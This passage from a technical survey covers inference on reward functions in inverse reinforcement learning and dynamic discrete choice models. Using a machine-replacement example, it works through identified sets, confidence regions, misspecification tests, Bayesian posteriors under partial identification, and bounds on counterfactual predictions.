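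Suppose the owner keeps worn machines 1% of the time. The probability that a log contains no such case is then 0.37 with 100 observations of a worn machine and 0.05 with 300. If the log misses the action, the analyst's set is too large but still contains the true reward. Mistaking a suboptimal action for an optimal one is worse, because the set can then exclude the true reward. Suppose c is really −0.5, and the owner once keeps a worn machine because the new one arrives late. An analyst who assumes exact optimality would conclude from this single observation that c is 0.241.

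Metelli and colleagues rule out rare actions by assuming a known minimum probability, π_min, for every action the expert takes. To show why they need this assumption, they construct problems in which the expert either always takes the same action or, in one state and period, takes another action with probability π_min. The two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, as in the earlier game with a rare action.

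Any method with an error below one half has to tell these cases apart in every state and period. With S states and H periods, it needs on average at least

SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

queries. For 100 states, ten periods, π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 57,000. The required accuracy ε does not appear in the formula because the two sets are equally far apart whatever ε is.

The guarantee also depends on choosing π_min correctly. An analyst who sets it at 0.05 needs only 59 observations in a state for a 95% chance of seeing any given action the expert takes there. If the expert actually takes some action 1% of the time, 59 observations will miss it 55% of the time.

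Under the random-shock model, the set does not jump. The formula for the rewards that fit contains ln p(a|s), so for given values V, a fall in p from 1% to 0.9% lowers the action's reward by only 0.105. But as p approaches zero, ln p falls without limit and becomes hard to estimate. When p is 0.01, the analyst needs about 38,000 observations in that state to estimate ln p to within 0.1 with 95% probability, far more than she needs to see the action at least once.

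If the action never appears in 300 observations, the plug-in estimate of ln p is minus infinity, but the 95% upper confidence limit for p is 0.0099, which puts ln p at no more than −4.61. For given V, the action's reward then has an upper limit but no lower limit. Exact optimality also gives only an upper limit on the reward of an untaken action.

### Restrictions that make the set jump

Analysts often restrict rewards to make the set smaller. Metelli and colleagues give examples of three common restrictions under which a small error in the transition probabilities can greatly change the estimated set.

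One restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's setting. Suppose an owner can send her machine to workshop A, which returns it sound with probability 0.51, or to workshop B, where the probability is 0.50. She always chooses A. Since the choice of workshop has no reward of its own, this implies that a sound machine is worth at least as much to her as a faulty one. An analyst who estimates A's rate as 0.49 would conclude the opposite. The true set contains a reward of 1 for a sound machine and −1 for a faulty one, while the nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both. The sets are at least 1 apart, and this would still be so if A's true rate were 0.5001 and the estimate 0.4999.

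Without the restriction, the analyst could explain the same choice by adding 0.02 to the reward for using workshop A, so the error would move the set very little.

Assuming that rewards stay the same over time can cause a similar jump. Suppose an owner has a machine for two periods and runs it gently in the first and hard in the second. A sound machine earns 1 when she runs it hard and 0.997 when she runs it gently, and a damaged one earns 0.5 either way. The machine stays sound with probability 0.51 after gentle running and 0.50 after hard running. By running it gently in the first period, she gives up 0.003 in that period and gains 0.005 on average in the second.

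Suppose the analyst estimates the 0.51 as 0.49. The owner's choice in the second period implies that hard running earns at least as much as gentle running. Gentle running in the first period then makes sense only if a damaged machine earns at least as much as a sound one. The nearest reward that fits is 0.75 in every case, which is 0.25 from the original. Metelli and colleagues use this reward to show that the sets are at least 0.25 apart, but the true distance is larger, because the owner's behaviour would still be optimal if a damaged machine earned −1 instead of 0.5. The nearest reward in the estimated set would then be 1 away.

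A third restriction excludes degenerate rewards, such as zero everywhere, by requiring every untaken action to be worse than the expert's by some margin. Suppose a problem lasts 101 periods, and the expert's action leads to a permanently good state with probability 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the alternative. Her action is better by as much as possible if it has an immediate reward of 1 and the alternative −1, and if the good state earns 1 in each later period and the bad state −1. The difference is then 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4. If the analyst requires a margin of 4 but estimates the expert's probability as 0.50, both actions have the same future and their immediate rewards can differ by at most 2. No reward fits, so the estimated set is empty. (The paper's formal definition also allows untaken actions to tie with the expert's, in which case the zero reward would still fit. The proof does not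 allow ties.)

A margin of 4 is extreme because it is the largest the true problem allows. With a margin of 1, the estimated set would not be empty. The first two examples are more worrying in practice because the restrictions look harmless. In both, two actions lead to nearly the same next states, and the restriction leaves this small difference as the only possible explanation for the expert's choice. Keeping and replacing a machine lead to clearly different states, so the earlier assumption of equal replacement payoffs did not cause a jump.

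### Adding slack

If p is the probability that workshop A returns a sound machine, the owner's choice implies

(p − 0.5)[r(sound) − r(faulty)] ≥ 0.

If p is exactly 0.5, every reward fits. But the estimate of p is almost never exactly 0.5, so the plug-in set contains only half of the rewards, however large the sample is, and does not converge to the identified set.

Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer solve this problem by adding slack to the criterion function. The analyst keeps every reward for which the sample size n times the squared estimated violation is at most c_n, rather than only rewards with no estimated violation. The cutoff c_n grows without limit but more slowly than n, and a common choice is ln n. For a reward that fits, n times the squared violation stays within a stable range, so c_n eventually exceeds it. With c_n = ln n, the analyst accepts violations up to √(ln n/n). This bound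 shrinks to zero, so she eventually drops the rewards that do not fit.

The set with slack, however, shrinks slowly when p is close to 0.5. If A's true rate is 0.51 and the estimate is exactly right, the analyst needs about 25,000 observations before the set with slack excludes any reward. With that many observations, the plug-in set would be on the correct side more than 99.9% of the time. Even with a million observations, the set with slack still contains rewards under which a faulty machine is worth up to 0.37 more than a sound one. The theory also does not determine the exact amount of slack, since 2 ln n would work as well as ln n in the limit.

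The slack has to be added to the inequality. Enlarging the plug-in set by 0.1 in each reward, as with the regions built from PAC guarantees, would not be enough here because some of the missing rewards are a distance of 1 from the set. The set with slack is also only an estimate. The probability that it contains the identified set approaches one as the sample grows, but the method does not guarantee 95% coverage at any particular sample size.

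### Limits formed by a minimum

When several inequalities limit the same reward, the plug-in set tends to be too small. Suppose the exactly optimal owner runs machines at two sites with the same rewards, and the analyst estimates the wear rate at each site from 500 observations. Each site gives an upper limit on c, and the lower of the two applies. If both wear rates are 0.5, both true limits are 0.241, and each estimated limit has a standard error of 0.017. The lower estimated limit averages 0.232 and is too low in 75% of samples. With ten such sites, the lowest estimated limit would average 0.215 and be too low in 99.9% of samples.

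Adding 0.01 to the smaller estimate corrects the bias if the two true limits are equal, but if one is much higher than the other, there is no bias to correct. The right correction depends on the gap between the true limits, measured in standard errors. The analyst can estimate this gap only with an error of about one standard error, however large the sample is.

The minimum of two limits has a kink where they are equal, so it is not differentiable in the parameters of the data distribution. Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, prove that no sequence of estimators of such a quantity is locally asymptotically unbiased. Roughly, this means that no estimator, however it is corrected, can remove the bias for all problems close to the kink, even in large samples. The same is true of median bias, the tendency to be too low more often than too high,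 or the reverse.

Hirano and Porter suggest other criteria for such problems, including one-sided quantile unbiasedness. For an upper limit on c, the analyst could require an estimate at least as high as the true limit in at least half of all samples. Adding 0.0094 to the smaller of the two estimates achieves this. The adjusted estimate is high enough in 50% of samples if the two true limits are equal and in 71% if they are far apart. Confidence regions from test inversion are one-sided in the same sense, because their coverage must be at least 95% but can be higher.

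Another approach is to assume that there are no ties. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies intervals whose ends are the optimal values of linear programs. The limits on a single reward also have this form when all the restrictions on rewards are linear. The paper's conditions ensure that small changes in the choice probabilities don't change which combination of constraints determines each end. Each end is then locally linear in those probabilities, so its plug-in estimate is approximately normal in large samples. But an analyst who observes two nearly equal limits can't tell from the data whether they are far enough apart for the approximation to work.

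PAC guarantees avoid this difficulty because they require only continuity. If every estimated limit is within ε of its true value, so is the smallest one, whether or not there are ties. The guarantee bounds the size of the error, but the estimate can still be too low most of the time.

### When wrong assumptions shorten the region

Earlier we assumed that the reward for replacing a machine is the same in both states and at most zero, and that the reward for keeping one is at least zero. Now suppose the reward for replacing is −1 in both states, but some owners lose money when they keep a worn machine, so the assumption about keeping is false for them. The table shows five owners who all replace new machines 10% of the time and follow the softmax model. The confidence regions are for 500 decisions in each state, with observed replacement rates equal to the true ones. They extend 1.96 standard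 errors beyond each estimated endpoint.

| Chance of replacing a worn machine | True reward for keeping a worn machine | True reward for keeping a new machine | Region for keeping a new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.92 | 1.25 to 3.33 |
| 0.85 | −0.81 | 2.16 | 2.68 to 3.57 |
| 0.90 | −1.22 | 2.19 | 3.08 to 3.60 |
| 0.93 | −1.58 | 2.20 | 3.41 to 3.61 |
| 0.95 | −1.92 | 2.21 | empty |

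The assumption is correct only for the first owner, and hers is the only region that contains the true reward. For the others, the region gets shorter as the assumption becomes less accurate. Under the assumptions, the fourth owner's behaviour implies that the reward is at least 3.78 and at most 3.20, which no value can satisfy. Her region contains the few values that violate both limits by too little for the test to reject them. A reader who saw only this region would mistakenly think the data were very informative.

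Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, call this spurious precision and show that it affects standard tests and confidence sets for moment inequalities when the identified set is empty. An analyst who gets an empty region can at least tell that something is wrong, but may mistake a short region for a good result.

Using only some of the assumptions can hide the conflict, which is the drawback of outer sets that Molinari describes. Suppose two analysts both assume equal replacement rewards. One adds only the assumption that the reward for replacing is never positive, and concludes that the fourth owner's reward for keeping a new machine is at most 3.20. The other adds only the assumption that the reward for keeping is never negative, and concludes that it is at least 3.78. Neither set is empty, yet they have no value in common. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified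 Models* proves that such contradictions can arise whenever the data refute a model in a broad class that includes conditional moment inequalities. It proposes considering every minimal relaxation of the refuted model, which here means looking at both conclusions.

### What specification tests can detect

A specification test checks whether any parameter satisfies all the restrictions. The simplest version rejects the model when the 95% confidence region is empty. If the model is correct, the region contains the true value at least 95% of the time, so it is empty at most 5% of the time. But this test often fails to reject wrong models. For the fourth owner, it would reject the model in only about 16% of logs.

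A more powerful test checks directly whether the restrictions conflict. With equal replacement payoffs, the sign assumptions require the payoff from keeping a worn machine to be at least as high as the payoff from replacing it. The analyst can estimate the payoff from keeping minus the payoff from replacing, and reject the model if this difference is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. This test rejects in about 88% of logs for the fourth owner, but in only 33% for the third. It almost never rejects for the second owner, and a longer log would not help, because some rewards satisfy all the assumptions and reproduce her behaviour exactly, even though the true reward is not one of them.

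Andrews and Kwon therefore warn against treating a failure to reject as evidence that the model is correct. They propose confidence sets that remain valid when no parameter satisfies every inequality. In that case, the sets cover a pseudo-true parameter instead of the true one. For the fourth owner, a natural pseudo-true value is 3.49, which comes closest to satisfying both limits and misses each by 0.29. An ordinary 95% interval for this value runs from 3.15 to 3.83, more than three times the length of the region in the table, so it no longer looks too precise. But it still misses the owner's actual reward of 2.20, because it is an interval for the pseudo-true value, which depends on the assumptions.

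They also develop diagnostics meant to avoid the low power of specification tests. One way to apply this idea to the machine is to report the largest conflict between the assumptions that is consistent with the data. For the third owner, the estimated conflict is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so a one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.52, which is more informative than reporting that the test did not reject. For the second owner, however, even this diagnostic would show little wrong, because her behaviour does not conflict with the assumptions.

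A specification test cannot check whether an expert is optimal if the rewards are unrestricted. A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, and the softmax model can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. The test would also miss a wrong discount factor, which can badly distort the inferred rewards.

The test needs outside information about the rewards. Suppose the analyst knows the other rewards, as in the earlier test of c, and learns from the accounts that keeping a worn machine earns 0.5. If an owner who always replaces worn machines is exactly optimal, keeping one can earn at most 0.241. The reward of 0.5 is so far above this limit that the test rejects decisively.

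If c is unknown, behaviour at two sites can also refute the model. Suppose the owner keeps worn machines where the wear rate is 0.5 but replaces them where it is 0.9. Her choice at the first site implies that c is at least 0.241, and her choice at the second implies that it is at most −0.006, so no single value fits both. She may be making mistakes, but it is also possible that c differs between the sites, that her discount factor is not 0.9, or that she has wrong beliefs about how fast the machines wear out.

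A test of exact optimality can also reject the model because of a few mistakes. If the owner replaces worn machines at both sites but mistakenly keeps one at each, she appears indifferent at both, which requires c to equal both 0.241 and −0.006. To avoid such rejections, the analyst has to allow for random shocks or a limited loss from mistakes. If the analyst allows a limited loss, the test no longer checks whether the owner is optimal, only whether some admissible reward keeps her loss within the limit.

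## What does a Bayesian posterior say about rewards the data cannot separate?

A Bayesian analyst assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of sorting rewards into those that fit the data and those that don't. This posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the observed choices, then rescaled. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to IRL in 2007. They assume the expert follows the Boltzmann model discussed earlier, where the parameter α measures how reliably she picks good actions. They sample rewards from the posterior with a random walk and can use the average of the samples as an estimate.

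The posterior has a single average even when many rewards fit, so the identification problem seems to disappear. Bayes' rule shows where the answer comes from. For any two rewards,

posterior(r₁)/posterior(r₂) = [prior(r₁)/prior(r₂)] × [likelihood(r₁)/likelihood(r₂)].

If two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities, their likelihood ratio is one for every possible data log, so their posterior ratio equals their prior ratio no matter how much data arrives. Potential shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged both here and in the softmax model, so the relative probabilities of all shaped versions of a reward stay the same as in the prior.

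### Two priors on one payoff

Let x be the owner's payoff for keeping a new machine. If replacement payoffs are equal and the earlier sign assumptions hold, x lies between 1.473 and 2.921. One analyst has a flat prior over this interval. Another thinks worn machines usually still earn something, so her prior density is proportional to the payoff for keeping a worn machine, x − 1.473. Both have unlimited data.

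| Prior within the interval | Posterior mean | Central 95% of the posterior | Probability that x exceeds 2.197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.20 | 1.51 to 2.89 | 0.50 |
| Rising | 2.44 | 1.70 to 2.90 | 0.75 |

The data determine the interval, but everything else in the table comes from the priors.

A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior that is flat for some rewards is usually not flat for others. Suppose the analyst drops the assumption of equal replacement payoffs, so that x can be anything from 0.588 to 9.440. If her prior is flat over the pairs of replacement payoffs that satisfy the sign assumptions, the density of x peaks at 2.921 and falls to zero at both ends. She would seem to have learned that extreme values of x are unlikely, although they fit the owner's choices as well as 2.921 does.

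### Credible regions that are too small

In ordinary problems, a 95% credible region, which has posterior probability 0.95, is also approximately a 95% confidence region in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this fails for partially identified parameters. In large samples, the region with the highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a frequentist confidence region extends beyond it. Liao and Simoni's *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) reaches the same conclusion under weaker assumptions about the distribution of the data.

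In the machine example, the posterior concentrates on the identified interval as the log grows, so a 95% credible region can leave out parts of that interval that hold 5% of the posterior probability. The next table uses the flat prior and a normal approximation. Its last two columns show how often the credible interval would contain the owner's true payoff if that payoff were at either end of the identified set.

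| Decisions in each state | Typical 95% credible interval | Coverage if x is 1.473 | Coverage if x is 2.921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.45 to 3.03 | 58% | 70% |
| 50,000 | 1.51 to 2.89 | 0.1% | 4% |

More data makes coverage worse at both ends, because sampling error no longer stretches the interval past them.

Chen, Christensen and Tamer found the same pattern in simulations in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016). In a simulated survey of 1,000 people with about 6% of answers missing, the middle 90% of the posterior for the average answer contained the whole identified set in about 40% of samples. In a simulated game between two firms, the corresponding interval for one firm's basic profit from entry contained the identified set in 40% of samples of 100 markets but only 3% of samples of 1,000.

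The game also shows how a flat prior can favour some values. Chen and colleagues' prior was flat over all six parameters, yet the posterior favoured weak effects of a rival on profit. Weak effects appear in more of the parameter combinations that fit the data, because a weak effect fits with any correlation between the firms' shocks, whereas a strong one fits only if the correlation is high.

### A posterior on the set

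The ends of the interval, L and U, are functions of the owner's replacement rates, p for new machines and q for worn ones, and the data determine both rates. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, therefore put a prior only on quantities like p and q, so the analyst needs no prior on x. She draws many pairs (p, q) from the posterior and uses the earlier formulas to compute L and U for each pair, which gives a posterior for the whole interval.

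She can then answer questions by counting draws. The table uses the log with 500 decisions in each state and a normal approximation.

| Question | What she counts | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Could x be 3? | Draws with 3 between L and U | 0.35 |
| Must x be above 1.4? | Draws with L above 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Could x be above 3.2? | Draws with U above 3.2 | 0.09 |
| Does any reward fit? | Draws with L no greater than U | almost 1 |

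As the log grows, these probabilities approach one for true statements about the identified set and zero for false ones, but they don't converge at the set's boundary. If the true U is 2.921, the posterior probability that U is at least 2.921 is roughly uniform between zero and one across logs, so it falls below 0.05 in about 5% of them. Keeping every x whose posterior probability of belonging to the set is at least 0.05 therefore gives the earlier region for each value, [1.29, 3.27].

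To cover the whole set, she chooses an interval that contains [L, U] in 95% of draws. One such interval is the earlier region for the whole set, [1.25, 3.33]. Kline and Tamer prove that such credible sets have exact frequentist coverage in large samples under certain conditions. The result is pointwise and not necessarily uniform, so coverage can still be inaccurate for an owner whose interval is very short.

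*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses a simpler construction. The analyst finds a 95% credible region for the choice probabilities and takes the union of the identified sets for all the probabilities in it. For the machine, the result is an interval of about [1.20, 3.44]. Its coverage is at least 95% in large samples, but the interval is wider than necessary because it allows for errors in p and q that hardly affect x.

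### All priors at once

An analyst who prefers to make statements about x itself can check how much those statements depend on the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) use one prior for what the data determine, here p and q, and consider every possible prior for x within [L, U], each of which gives a posterior.

*Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) explains how to summarise all these posteriors using the same draws. The lowest possible posterior mean of x is the average of L over the draws, and the highest is the average of U. For the machine, these are about 1.473 and 2.921. A prior that always puts x at L produces the lower limit. Every posterior in the class gives a 95% robust credible interval at least 95% probability. One such interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of L to the 97.5th percentile of U, which is again [1.25, 3.33]. *Projection Inference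 for set-identified SVARs* (2025) describes Giacomini and Kitagawa's own version, which is the shortest interval that contains [L, U] in 95% of draws. Here it is about [1.23, 3.31], which is hardly shorter.

The probability of a claim also has a range, from the share of draws in which every x in the interval satisfies the claim to the share in which at least one does. For the claim that x exceeds 2.197, the range is practically 0 to 1, so the analysts' answers of 0.50 and 0.75 came entirely from their priors. For the claim that x exceeds 1.4, the range is 0.74 to 1, so the data support the claim whatever prior is used within the interval.

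Most applications so far are to structural vector autoregressions, macroeconomic models in which several explanations often fit the same data. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some of these applications, much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came from the part of the prior that the data cannot revise.

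The robust interval is also a valid confidence region for the identified set in large samples, under conditions that *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) attributes to Giacomini and Kitagawa. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), the range of posterior means converges to the identified set with any gaps filled in. For example, if the identified set for the discount factor consisted of two separate intervals, the range would also include the values between them, which are outside the set.

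An analyst who must act on the posterior can compute each action's worst loss over the identified set in each draw, average it over the draws, and choose the action with the smallest average. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses this rule because it does not depend on a prior within the set. If the action is to report one number for x and the loss is absolute error, the rule gives a number close to the midpoint, 2.20, which could be wrong by about 0.72.

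### Regions from a quasi-posterior

These methods need a posterior for the choice probabilities, which is awkward when the model restricts those probabilities. Chen and colleagues' airline data involve 24 choice probabilities, but their model has only 17 parameters, so some draws of the probabilities would fit no parameter values. The same could happen in IRL if the analyst restricts the reward to a weighted sum of a few features.

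Chen and colleagues instead draw whole parameter vectors θ from a quasi-posterior, which is proportional to the prior times exp(nLₙ(θ)), where n is the sample size and Lₙ(θ) measures how well θ fits the data. If Lₙ is the average log-likelihood of a correct model, this is the ordinary posterior. The analyst computes Lₙ(θ) for every draw and uses the 5th percentile of these values as a cutoff. The 95% region contains every θ whose Lₙ(θ) is at least the cutoff, whether or not it was drawn.

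Rewards that lead to the same choice probabilities fit the data equally well, so this region includes either all of them or none. With a flat prior, it is also the region of highest posterior density for the whole parameter vector. Chen and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Moon and Schorfheide, whose result assumes a different kind of prior.

The cutoff works because twice the drop in total log-likelihood from the best fit has about the same distribution across posterior draws as it has at the true parameter across repeated samples. For the machine, this is a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because the data determine two numbers, p and q. In a complicated model the analyst may not know how many numbers the data determine, but the simulation still gives the right cutoff.

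An interval for a single reward, such as x, would be wider than necessary if we took it from the joint region. The procedure for one reward has three steps.

1. For each draw of θ, find every x that could produce the same choice probabilities, which for the machine is an interval [L, U].
2. For each such x, find the best fit to the actual data that any parameter vector with that x can achieve, and record the worst of these fits.
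3. Take the 5th percentile of the recorded fits, and keep every x whose best fit is at least this good.

For the machine, the result is about [1.25, 3.33]. For single parameters only, a valid shortcut is to keep x if twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84. The shortcut is sometimes slightly conservative, but here it gives the same interval.

The three-step procedure covered the set in about 92% of samples in the survey simulation, where the middle 90% of the posterior covered it in 40%. Chen and colleagues also prove that the procedure is uniformly valid over classes of distributions that include both point-identified and partially identified cases. Their proof requires a statistically optimal criterion, such as a correct likelihood, so the guarantee does not apply to a softmax likelihood when the owner's shocks don't follow the distribution that softmax assumes.

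### Choices that vary with continuous conditions

If a machine's wear is measured in running hours rather than by a label such as new or worn, the analyst has to estimate choice probabilities as a function of those hours. Economists often group such a variable into a few categories, which can discard information about the parameters.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) puts a prior on the function instead. It breaks the choice among several options into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. The agent takes option 1 with probability q₁(x), otherwise option 2 with probability q₂(x), and so on, where x now stands for the observed conditions. Each q is a logistic transformation of a Gaussian process, a random function that is usually similar at nearby values of x. The analyst draws these functions from the posterior and,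 for each draw, calculates the choice probabilities at the observed conditions and finds the identified set.

They prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior for the set concentrates around the true set in Hausdorff distance. If no parameter fits the true choice probabilities, the posterior probability that the set is empty approaches one. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 people making repeated yes-or-no choices, the posterior concentrated more tightly around the true set as the sample grew. These results concern consistency, which does not by itself guarantee that a credible set has 95% coverage.

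In the machine example, with 500 decisions in each state, the probability of an empty set is about 0.89 for the owner who replaces 90% of worn machines and violates the sign assumptions. It is only 0.12 for the owner who replaces 85%, although she violates them too. As with the earlier specification test, more data would not help detect her violation.

When the set is empty, the analyst can report the parameters that fit best. Tamer and Walker warn that the posterior for this substitute set can be misleadingly precise, because small errors in the choice probabilities can leave only part of the set as the best fit. They recommend also including parameters that fit almost as well.

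Their framework does not directly cover a forward-looking owner. Each inequality involves the choice probabilities under one set of conditions, whereas her payoffs also depend on her later choices and on how the machine will wear. Norets and Tang's Bayesian method handles such dynamics, but only with finitely many states.

### When a prior is information

A Bayesian can reply that coverage at the ends of the set is the wrong standard. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021), for example, studies posteriors for identified sets and deliberately does not consider frequentist properties. If an analyst knows something about x that is not in the log, ignoring it wastes information. The flat prior's interval almost always misses the true payoff for owners at the ends of the set, but such owners may be rare. If many owners have the same replacement rates and their payoffs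 are spread evenly over the set, the interval contains the true payoff for 95% of them.

This defence depends on the prior matching the actual distribution of payoffs. With unlimited data, the rising prior gives the interval [1.70, 2.90]. This interval contains the true value for only 83% of owners if payoffs are evenly distributed, and for 71% if low payoffs are as common as the analyst thought high ones were. The analyst could not detect the mistake from any log of these owners' choices. The analyst therefore needs evidence for the prior from outside the log, such as accounts from similar firms. To use invoices for replacements, the analyst must also know how much money one unit of payoff is worth, because the softmax model measures payoffs in units of the random shocks.

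Ramachandran and Amir compared priors in simulated adventure games, where they knew the true rewards. With real demonstrations, an analyst doesn't know the true rewards, but she can measure how much her conclusions depend on the prior. For each reward her sampler draws, she can consider every shaped version within her limits, for example between −1 and 1. If she knows α, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, she can find the smallest and largest values of any one reward entry with two linear programs per draw. Averaging the smallest values and the largest values separately over the draws gives the two ends of Giacomini and Kitagawa's range of posterior means, which she can report next to the mean from her own prior.

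## How are predictions bounded when the reward is known only as a set?

Suppose a manufacturer improves the machine so that a new one wears out with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5 if the owner keeps it. The manufacturer wants to predict how often she will then replace a worn one. Economists call this a counterfactual, meaning a prediction of behaviour or welfare after a change in payoffs, transitions or available actions. Rewards that fit the owner's log equally well may predict different behaviour after the change. If they all predict the same behaviour, the counterfactual is identified even though the reward is not.

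### What a prediction needs

Take the original softmax owner, who replaces 10% of new machines and 50% of worn ones and has a discount factor of 0.9. Every reward that fits her choices has the form ln p(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)|s,a] for some V. Let p′ and V′ be her choice probabilities and values after the change, and let E′ be the average over next states under the new transition probabilities. Her reward has not changed, so

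ln p′(a|s) + V′(s) − βE′[V′(s′)|s,a] = ln p(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)|s,a].

Write G(s) = V′(s) − V(s) for her gain from the change. Rearranging gives

ln p′(a|s) + G(s) − βE′[G(s′)|s,a] = ln p(a|s) + β(E′[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a]).

The left side has the form of a reward that fits p′ in the new environment, so the owner will behave there like an agent whose reward is the right side. The right side contains V, which the log does not determine.

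If the transitions stay the same and the analyst adds a known amount g(s,a) to the payoffs, the right side becomes ln p(a|s) + g(s,a). V drops out, so every reward that fits gives the same prediction. V also drops out if an action becomes unavailable, because the equation still holds for the remaining actions.

The improvement changes the next-state probabilities only when the owner keeps a new machine, so V enters the right side only through 0.9 × 0.25 × D = 0.225D, where D = V(new) − V(worn). If D is 0, the owner doesn't care whether her machine is new or worn, her gain is zero, and she still replaces worn machines half the time. If D is ln 5, or 1.609, solving the equations for both states gives G(new) − G(worn) = 0.414. She then replaces worn machines with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9 × 0.414)) = 0.592, because a new machine now lasts longer. If D is −5, she replaces them with probability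 0.19.

The table shows the predicted probability of replacing a worn machine after three changes, under the assumptions from earlier sections.

| Assumptions added to the softmax model | Wear rate cut to 0.25 | 0.5 added to the payoff of replacing | Payoff of replacing multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost anything | 0.576 | almost anything |
| Keeping pays at least 0, replacing at most 0 | 0.500 to 0.955 | 0.576 | 0.500 to 0.794 |
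| Replacing pays the same in both states | 0.592 | 0.576 | almost anything |
| Both of these | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.500 to 0.545 |

Predicting the effect of the 0.5 subsidy requires no assumptions about the reward. Predicting the effect of a 20% cut in the replacement cost does, because the size of the cut in units of reward depends on that cost, which can't be determined from the log. For the lower wear rate, assuming equal replacement payoffs for new and worn machines is enough to identify the prediction, since this fixes D at 1.609 and the level of the payoffs doesn't matter. If replacing a worn machine may cost up to 0.5 more than replacing a new one, the prediction becomes an interval from 0.592 to 0.618. The prediction reaches the much higher limit of 0.955 only if replacing a worn machine costs 14.5 and replacing a new one costs zero.

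### Which counterfactuals are identified

Several economists had already shown that known additions to payoffs give identified predictions of behaviour and that changes in transitions generally do not. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended these results to almost any change in the model. Removing an action gives an identified prediction, though further conditions apply if some states disappear with it. Giving one group of agents another group's payoffs does not give an identified prediction, except in special cases. Other changes to payoffs, such as percentage subsidies, give identified predictions only under restrictive conditions that the analyst must check against the estimated transitions.

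Assumptions about the form of payoffs can help, as equal replacement payoffs did above. Many applied papers predict what happens when market conditions become more volatile or their long-run average shifts. These are changes in transitions, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published examples are identified under the parametric payoffs assumed in those papers. This finding is reassuring only if the assumed form is correct.

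In general, identified behaviour is necessary for identified welfare but not sufficient. The subsidy of 0.5 raises the owner's welfare by 1.45 if she starts with a new machine and by 1.66 if she starts with a worn one, whichever reward is hers. But suppose she instead receives a payment every period, whatever she does, equal to her own cost of replacing a machine. The payment doesn't affect her choices, so her predicted behaviour is identified, but her welfare rises by ten times her replacement cost, which the analyst doesn't know.

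Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show how much this matters with a model of firms that enter and leave a market. To identify the model, an analyst usually sets fixed costs or scrap values to zero. If she wrongly sets fixed costs to zero, operating looks more profitable than it is, so her estimates of entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. She then overestimates the value of a subsidy set as a percentage of entry costs, and the model exaggerates how often firms enter and leave. If she wrongly sets scrap values to zero, her estimates of entry costs are too low, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

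Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues find the same problem in data on American farmland, where owners choose whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch between uses. An earlier study had assumed that some switching costs were zero. They reject this assumption using land resale prices, which provide information about the value function V that choices alone cannot. The old and new estimates still imply the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, since that response is identified. But the implied responses to higher replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax would cause, differ even in direction. The test relies on further assumptions about land markets, because resale prices have to measure V.

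### How large is the set of predictions?

When a prediction is not identified, the analyst can compute all the values it could take. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do this without first estimating a single payoff function. They choose a reference action J and write the payoffs of every other action a as an affine function of the payoffs of J:

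π_a = M_a π_J + b_a, with M_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

Here π_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under a, and b_a depends on the choice probabilities and the transitions. When replacement is the reference action, these are the two equations used earlier to narrow the machine's plane of rewards. M has rows (1.45, −0.45) and (0.9, 0.1), and b is (2.921, 1.448).

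The same relation must hold after the change, with a new matrix M̃ and new choice probabilities. Cutting the wear rate to 0.25 changes the first row of M to (1.225, −0.225) and leaves the second as it was. Subtracting the two matrices gives

M − M̃ = rows (0.225, −0.225) and (0, 0),

which has rank one. This rank is the dimension of the set of predictions. The owner's two new replacement probabilities, one for each state, therefore lie on a curve, and D determines where on the curve they are. If replacement payoffs are equal, the only freedom left is to raise or lower both by the same amount. Multiplying M − M̃ by the vector (1, 1) gives zero, so the set of predictions shrinks to a point.

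For a more general change, in which the new payoffs are Hπ + g for a known matrix H and vector g, the rule uses the matrix

C = [I, −M̃] H [M; I],

where the last factor stacks M on top of an identity matrix. Known additions g do not appear in C. If the payoff of replacing falls by 20%, C is 0.2M, which has rank two, so the predicted pair can fill an area.

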